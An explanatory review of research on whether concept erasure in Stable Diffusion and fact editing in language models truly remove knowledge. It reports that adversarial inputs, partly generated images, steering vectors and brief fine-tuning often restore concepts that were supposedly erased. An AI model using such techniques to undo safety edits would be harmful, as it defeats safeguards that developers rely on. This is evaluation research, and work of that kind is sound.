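Stable Diffusion could still copy memorized photographs after researchers switched off the neurons or weights that seemed responsible. Concept erasure, which edits a model so that it no longer generates a named concept, may also leave the knowledge in place. If an edited model draws a barn when someone asks for a church, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still have that ability but no longer connect it to the word "church".

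### Avoidance and removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call these possibilities destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Removal makes the concept itself unlikely, whatever the prompt. Avoidance interferes with how a prompt guides generation, so the output moves away from a concept the model could still generate.

Bayes' rule helps to separate the two. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

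$$p(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c\mid x).$$

$p(x)$ is the probability that the model generates picture $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ measures how well prompt $c$ fits that picture. Removal lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of the concept, and avoidance changes $p(c\mid x)$.

Suppose that without a prompt, 1% of a model's pictures show churches, 1% barns and 98% other things. The word "church" fits a church with probability 0.9, a barn with probability 0.05 and anything else with probability 0.0001. The table shows what the model draws when someone asks for a church.

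| Model | Churches | Barns | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| After avoidance (the word carries no information) | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| After removal (the model never draws churches) | 0% | 83% | 17% |

An edit that removes a concept from the model and an edit that only keeps it out of the output can both pass the usual test, in which someone prompts the model for a church and checks that none appears. Lu and colleagues point out that a prompt of random letters also produces a coherent picture, so a coherent picture of something other than a church doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

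Avoidance and removal should give different results on other tests. After avoidance, the model can still draw churches, and a different input or a picture that already contains part of a church may make it do so. No input should make it draw a church after removal. Removal should also tend to replace churches with the same related concept each time, such as a barn, while avoidance should produce more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues also expected removal to do more damage to related concepts.

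### Seven erasure methods

Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects, including churches, parachutes and French horns, and three artists' styles. They used seven methods:

- UCE applies its formula to the cross-attention matrices.
- RECE repeats a similar formula to block inputs that still produce the concept.
- ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers.
- ESD-u fine-tunes the rest of the denoising network.
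- STEREO looks for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.
- The task-vector method subtracts the concept's task vector from the weights.
- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training on 500 pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at denoising them.

A classifier then checked the pictures for the erased object. It recognised these objects in about 78% of the unedited model's pictures. The table covers only the ten objects, and its last column shows how well the edited models still drew the objects that had not been erased.

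| Method | Erased object, ordinary prompts | Erased object, other inputs | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

After UCE, the model almost never drew the object from ordinary prompts, but with other inputs it drew the object nearly as often as the unedited model did. Avoidance would produce this result, and UCE's design makes it unsurprising. UCE changes how the network processes words but leaves the convolution weights unchanged, so whatever those weights contribute to drawing a parachute is still there.

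Gradient ascent looks much more like removal, since the object appeared in 0.6% of images either way. However, the edited models also drew unrelated objects about a third less often than the original. This general damage can't explain the whole effect, because the models still drew unrelated objects in more than half of the images. But the damage may make them respond less well to unusual inputs, which would make the removal look more complete than it is.

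The 71.2% for UCE does not measure how much knowledge the model kept, because the search itself may have supplied part of the recovered object. In the work on memorized images, a long enough search made the model reproduce even pictures it had not memorized. Lu and colleagues did not run their search on a model trained without any parachutes, so their results don't show how much the search contributed.

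Another of their tests avoids most of this problem. They kept the original prompt and added extra random noise while the edited model generated each picture. The noise contains no information about parachutes, yet the classifier detected a parachute in 21.9% of pictures after UCE and 30.7% after ESD-x, compared with 2.7% after gradient ascent. They used CLIP to pick the best of 24 attempts at each prompt, which raises these figures, but a model that no longer had the concept should not draw a parachute in any of the 24. This is probably the best evidence that UCE and ESD-x mostly make a model avoid a concept without removing it.

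Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Their figures support this for UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD, but the task-vector method and STEREO are harder to classify.

### Finishing a picture that another model started

A picture can also provide the context that a prompt no longer does. Lu and colleagues ran the unedited model for the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, then gave the unfinished picture to an edited model. The table compares the results with those from a separate test of altered prompts.

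| Method | Erased object, altered prompts | Erased object, unfinished pictures |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 21.0% | 54.8% |
| ESD-u | 16.6% | 36.9% |
| Task vector | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 45.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 21.2% |

RECE did about as well as gradient ascent on altered prompts, but it did worse than ESD-u on unfinished pictures. STEREO dropped from first place on altered prompts to third on unfinished pictures. The ranking for unfinished pictures is the same as the ranking for "other inputs" in the earlier table, so image context does not always change the order. These results mainly show that the altered prompts were a weak test of RECE and STEREO.

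An unfinished picture also contains information from the original model, perhaps including the outline of a parachute. When the original model had completed only five steps, the figure for STEREO fell from 21.2% to 3.2%, so the original model's steps probably supplied most of what the edited model needed. The figure for RECE fell only to 36.5%, which is harder to explain this way.

In another test, Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture and had each edited model fill it in. A lower CLIP score inside the square means less resemblance to the erased concept. The unedited model scored 29.5, STEREO 22.7, ESD-u 23.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and the task-vector method 25.9. The classifier still recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, but this means little because about four fifths of each original picture remained visible.

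ESD-u therefore did better than gradient ascent here, although other inputs had restored its erased objects far more often. Each method's score had a standard deviation of two to three points, so small differences between methods are not reliable. The example pictures are more informative because they show that a model that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style through a task vector could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

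The images that models produce in place of an erased concept are weaker evidence. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the edits, models edited with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to converge on one alternative, while those edited with ESD-x or ESD-u produced more varied pictures. This matches the predictions, but avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. With UCE, for example, an editor can choose what the model produces when given the erased name.

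### Undoing an erasure with a steering vector

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse weight edits by steering activations. They used features from sparse autoencoders to compare Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after erasure. They identified the features that had responded to cats and now responded less by using pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene.

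Shi and colleagues selected 30 of these features for each test and added the original model's average response back into the edited model, as a steering vector at each of three places in the network. They did not change the weights or the prompts.

They planned to test 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods, but 11 had too few usable cases. They counted a concept as recovered if the vectors restored it at least 20 percentage points more often than random features did and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. They used two rules for choosing where to steer.

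| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered under either rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles, copyrighted characters and logos | 39 | 14 |
| All | 67 | 40 |

The total of 40 overstates how well either rule works alone, since the rules recovered 22 and 37 combinations separately. Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling on the method. When they fixed the method in advance and tried to generate new pictures of cats after UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% for the same combination earlier. It found none with random features.

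The detector can also respond to fragments of a concept, such as cat fur without a cat. Three people judged a separate sample of pictures and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 for the chosen features, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A trial on the newer generator FLUX.1-schnell was less convincing, with 11 detections in 48 pictures for the chosen features and 8 for random ones.

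Failing to recover a concept did not show that the edit had removed it. For artistic styles, an ordinary mean-difference vector recovered the style 37% of the time on average, and the selected features 24% at the same places. The vector restored brushwork from Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner that the features mostly missed.

Success is hard to interpret too, because the vectors contain information about the concept from the original model. They could even produce the concept when the prompt did not mention it, so the edited model may have relied partly on that information to generate the cat. The effect did depend on the concept, since the right vectors succeeded 40% of the time and vectors for the wrong concept only 4%. Shi and colleagues accept that they cannot say how much the edited models retained, but their results suggest that the later layers could often still generate a cat when given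 a signal for one.

### Edited facts and the word "not"

An edit made with a method such as ROME or MEMIT passes the standard tests if the language model prefers the new answer to the old one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether the edited model's answer also depends on the rest of the sentence. One of their edits changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model still answered "English" when asked to complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is not.

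Nine editors each made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, using four sets of facts and two language models. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer exactly.

| Set of facts | MEMIT, normal | MEMIT, negated | AlphaEdit, normal | AlphaEdit, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
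| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

On three of the four sets, the model usually gave the new answer even when the sentence was negated. Wiki-Counterfact seems to be an exception if only exact answers are counted, but even there the new answer was more probable than the old one in 76% to 81% of negated sentences, depending on the editor. The problem also arose when Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert negated CounterFact statements, such as one saying that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. Given the positive version of the sentence, the model gave the negated answer (English, in this example) 81.5% of the time.

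Liu and colleagues suggest that the edits create a shortcut from the subject to the answer. This is likely because the editing methods change what a layer returns at the subject's last token, "Darrieux". In a left-to-right model, the vector at that token cannot depend on later words, so the edit makes the same change whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". Only the computation at later tokens can account for the negation.

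The same would be true of any fact the model learned in training and retrieves at the subject's last token, so an unedited model might also complete the negated sentence with "French". If it did so about as often as the edited model answered "English", the edited fact would behave like an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues did not run the unedited models on the negated sentences, so their results can't rule this out.

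Another reason to want that comparison is that "English" was a correct way to complete the negated sentence before the edit, since Darrieux's mother tongue was French. Some of the 69.4% could be answers the model would have given anyway. The experiment shows that edited models handle these sentences badly, but not how much of the problem the edits caused.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues gave each model the new statement and asked whether it was true. As a partial control, they left out facts for which the original model had answered neither "true" nor "false", and those for which the model answered "true" both before and after the edit. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, Llama answered "true" for 76.5% of the remaining statements and Qwen2.5-7B for only 31.2%, although they had produced the new answer 95.6% and 86.0% of the time, respectively, when completing the sentence.

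This filter is slightly biased against the editing methods, because it drops answers that stayed true but keeps those that changed from true to false. The true-or-false prompt also begins with instructions, which could change the key at the subject and weaken the edit. But a gap of more than 50 points in Qwen is large, and someone relying on an edited model would reasonably expect it to accept a statement it has just produced. The gap is stronger evidence of a shallow edit than the negation test result.

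Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that editing methods often score well by reproducing the target answer without overwriting what the model holds internally. They also find that repeated edits leave traces that make the original state harder to restore. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that even single edits consistently make models more uncertain and cause local conflicts that the usual tests miss.

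### When a shallow edit is enough

The strongest argument for these methods is that many edits do not need to change what a model knows. A company may only want its image generator to stop drawing a certain character when customers ask for it. If UCE does this on ordinary requests and barely affects other pictures, gradient ascent could be a worse choice even though it removes more.

This defence depends on the edit working for everything customers normally ask. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested six erasure methods, including UCE, and found that all of them failed on compositional prompts, which combine a concept with other elements. The methods also affected neighbouring concepts. Edited facts have a similar weakness, since asking whether a statement is true is an ordinary question.

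A shallow edit is also a poor choice if someone who can change the model has a reason to bring the concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that a small amount of further training often restored concepts that UCE and ESD had suppressed. Training can reteach a concept as well as uncover it, so this doesn't prove that the whole concept was still in the model. Either way, someone who releases a model's weights can't rely on such an edit to keep the concept out.

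It may be impossible to remove a concept completely without losing other knowledge. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, which is related. In experiments on small networks, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasing one concept without harming the others left some knowledge of the erased concept. Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image generators. Gradient ascent, STEREO and the task-vector method best resisted the inputs that brought objects back after UCE, but they also did the most damage to the model's ability to generate unrelated objects.
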